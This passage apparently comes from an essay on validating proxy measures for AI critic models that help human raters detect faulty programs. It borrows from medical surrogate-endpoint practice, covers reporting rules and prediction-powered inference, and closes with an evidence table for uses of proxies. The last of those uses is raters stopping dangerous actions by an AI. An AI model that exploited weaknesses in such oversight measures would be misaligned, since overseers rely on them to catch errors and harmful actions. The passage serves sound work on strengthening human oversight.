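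A developer could adopt a critic model provisionally under similar but stricter terms. The confirmatory experiment should start before release and measure detection and false alarms, not a second proxy. The developer should also set a date to withdraw the model unless the results support it. The experiment could give the critic model to a random half of the raters and slip programs with known answers into everyone's work. Medicare took a similar approach to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug approved because of its effect on a protein in the brain, by covering it only for patients in randomised trials that measured meaningful outcomes. Oversight experiments can take weeks rather than the years needed for drug trials, so developers have less excuse for leaving a tool unconfirmed.

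### Reporting what the proxy stands for

Readers also need to know when a result concerns only a proxy. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, set out nine items for the plan of a medical trial. Their CONSORT-Surrogate guideline covers the finished report. Adapted to a study of a critic model, the main requirements would be to:

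- say in the abstract that the main result is a proxy, and name the outcome it stands for;
- explain why the researchers used a proxy, which others they considered and why they chose this one;
- cite evidence that the proxy predicts error detection for this kind of tool, rater and output, or say that none exists;
- say whether the study is large enough to show a gain above the surrogate threshold effect;
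- discuss harms that the study could miss, such as false alarms or a loss of unaided skill;
- describe plans to measure the true outcome, and share the data if the study has already measured it.

Unless a team names the alternatives in advance, it can record six proxies and publish just the one that improved. Manyara and colleagues also advise collecting data on the true outcome even when a trial is too small to give a clear answer. Twenty such studies of critic models could together supply the data points for a trial-level analysis.

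These rules make weak evidence easier to recognise but don't make a proxy valid. They also address a gap in medicine. In a sample of trials from 2005 and 2006 cited by Manyara and colleagues, only 37 of the 109 reports that used a surrogate as the main outcome discussed its validity.

### The case for measuring errors directly

The simplest objection to validating a proxy is that a developer can often measure detection directly. The study of 50 critic models requires 12,000 reviews. Testing one new model directly, with 400 faulty programs and 400 sound ones, would take 800 if the unaided results were still usable. The proxy must therefore replace 15 direct tests to make up for the reviews used to validate it. In Schultzberg's example, with an R² of 0.6, the proxy settled only 20% of decisions and the rest still needed a test. If critic models behaved similarly, the developer would have to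 consider 75 new ones to replace 15 tests, and more to make up for the added work of audits.

This is a good reason not to run a large study only to validate a proxy. But a developer who is already testing many critic models with raters can record specificity and other proxies with little extra work. Darmon and colleagues found that teams often hadn't recorded the proxy in time or had stored it apart from the outcome, so it helps to plan the recording and storage at the start.

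A proxy can also make direct measurement cheaper. Suppose raters have accepted 5,000 programs, and an AI checker calls 6% of them faulty. Experts examine a random 200 and find that 10% are faulty, while the checker had flagged 7% of the same 200. The corrected estimate is

6% + (10% − 7%) = 9%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The experts' sample corrects the checker's average error. If the checker and the experts usually agree, the checker's verdicts on all 5,000 programs also reduce the chance error. The experts' sample must be representative, or the correction will be wrong. Nobody has to show that the checker would work for a different tool, because experts measure the true outcome each time.

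### Few tools, new models and unknown answers

Even if there are never 50 comparable tools, developers can create many versions of one critic model by changing its prompt, its length limit or how readily it comments. These versions provide enough data points to study that model's settings, but the relation between the proxy and real error detection may not hold for a critic built differently.

A single tool can expose a serious problem with a proxy, although validating the proxy takes more than ten. If a critic model greatly increases specificity but clearly lowers detection in a large, well-run experiment, then a gain in specificity does not guarantee better detection. Looking for such counterexamples is a sensible first use of a small budget.

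Models may also change faster than researchers can validate a proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large experiment with people can take months, while new AI models appear much more often. They propose using results from older models to predict from a new model's benchmark scores how much it will help people, and running experiments only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. This saves time, but it makes the benchmark scores a surrogate too. The relation between those scores and how much a model helps people is most doubtful when a new model is unlike its predecessors, which is also when a developer most needs the prediction.

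A better defence is to keep a trained pool of raters and a secret, regularly renewed set of programs, so that a small test of each new model takes days. If the measured detection rate is far from what the proxy predicted, the developer should stop using the proxy for that kind of model. Validation should also have an expiry date, even if no test has failed.

The hardest objection concerns tasks with no known right answer. As with a tool's benefit, an experimenter can check whether the relation between the proxy and detection holds as tasks with known answers get harder. Suppose a ten-point gain in specificity brings four more points of detection on easy programs, three on harder ones and two on the hardest. Extending the trend suggests one point at the next level, but the true figure could be zero or negative. Comparability is the assumption most at risk here, and a more elaborate index cannot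 fix that.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

How much evidence a proxy needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. The table lists a proposed standard of evidence for each use, based on the medical grades and the calculations for critic models.

| Use of the proxy | Evidence needed | Protection if the proxy is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which early designs to test with raters | A plausible reason and an individual-level association | Test a few low-scoring designs too |
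| Choosing between settings of a tool that already helps | Agreement on direction across a few dozen similar versions | Retest the chosen setting with raters |
| Releasing a tool provisionally | Individual-level evidence and good results from related tools | Randomised release with a deadline |
| Releasing a tool without testing raters | A close trial-level relation, probably from 50 or more tools, for detection and false alarms | Random audits |
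| Training a critic model on the proxy | The same, plus true outcomes measured at several stages of training | Stop when detection stops improving |
| Relying on raters to stop dangerous actions by an AI | Direct measurement of detection | Repeat the test whenever the AI, tool or raters change |

Even a mediocre proxy can be useful for early screening. Suppose the true gains in detection from 20 designs have a standard deviation of 7 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the designs' proxy scores. If gains and scores are both normally distributed, the five designs with the highest scores will raise detection by about four points more, on average, than five chosen at random. Some of the five will still be poor, but the test with raters can show which.

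Releasing a tool based on the same proxy would be much riskier because no test with raters would follow. For dangerous actions, even a close trial-level relation between the proxy and error detection isn't enough, because it describes average gains across tools. A critic model could raise average detection while making raters more likely to miss the most damaging kind of action.
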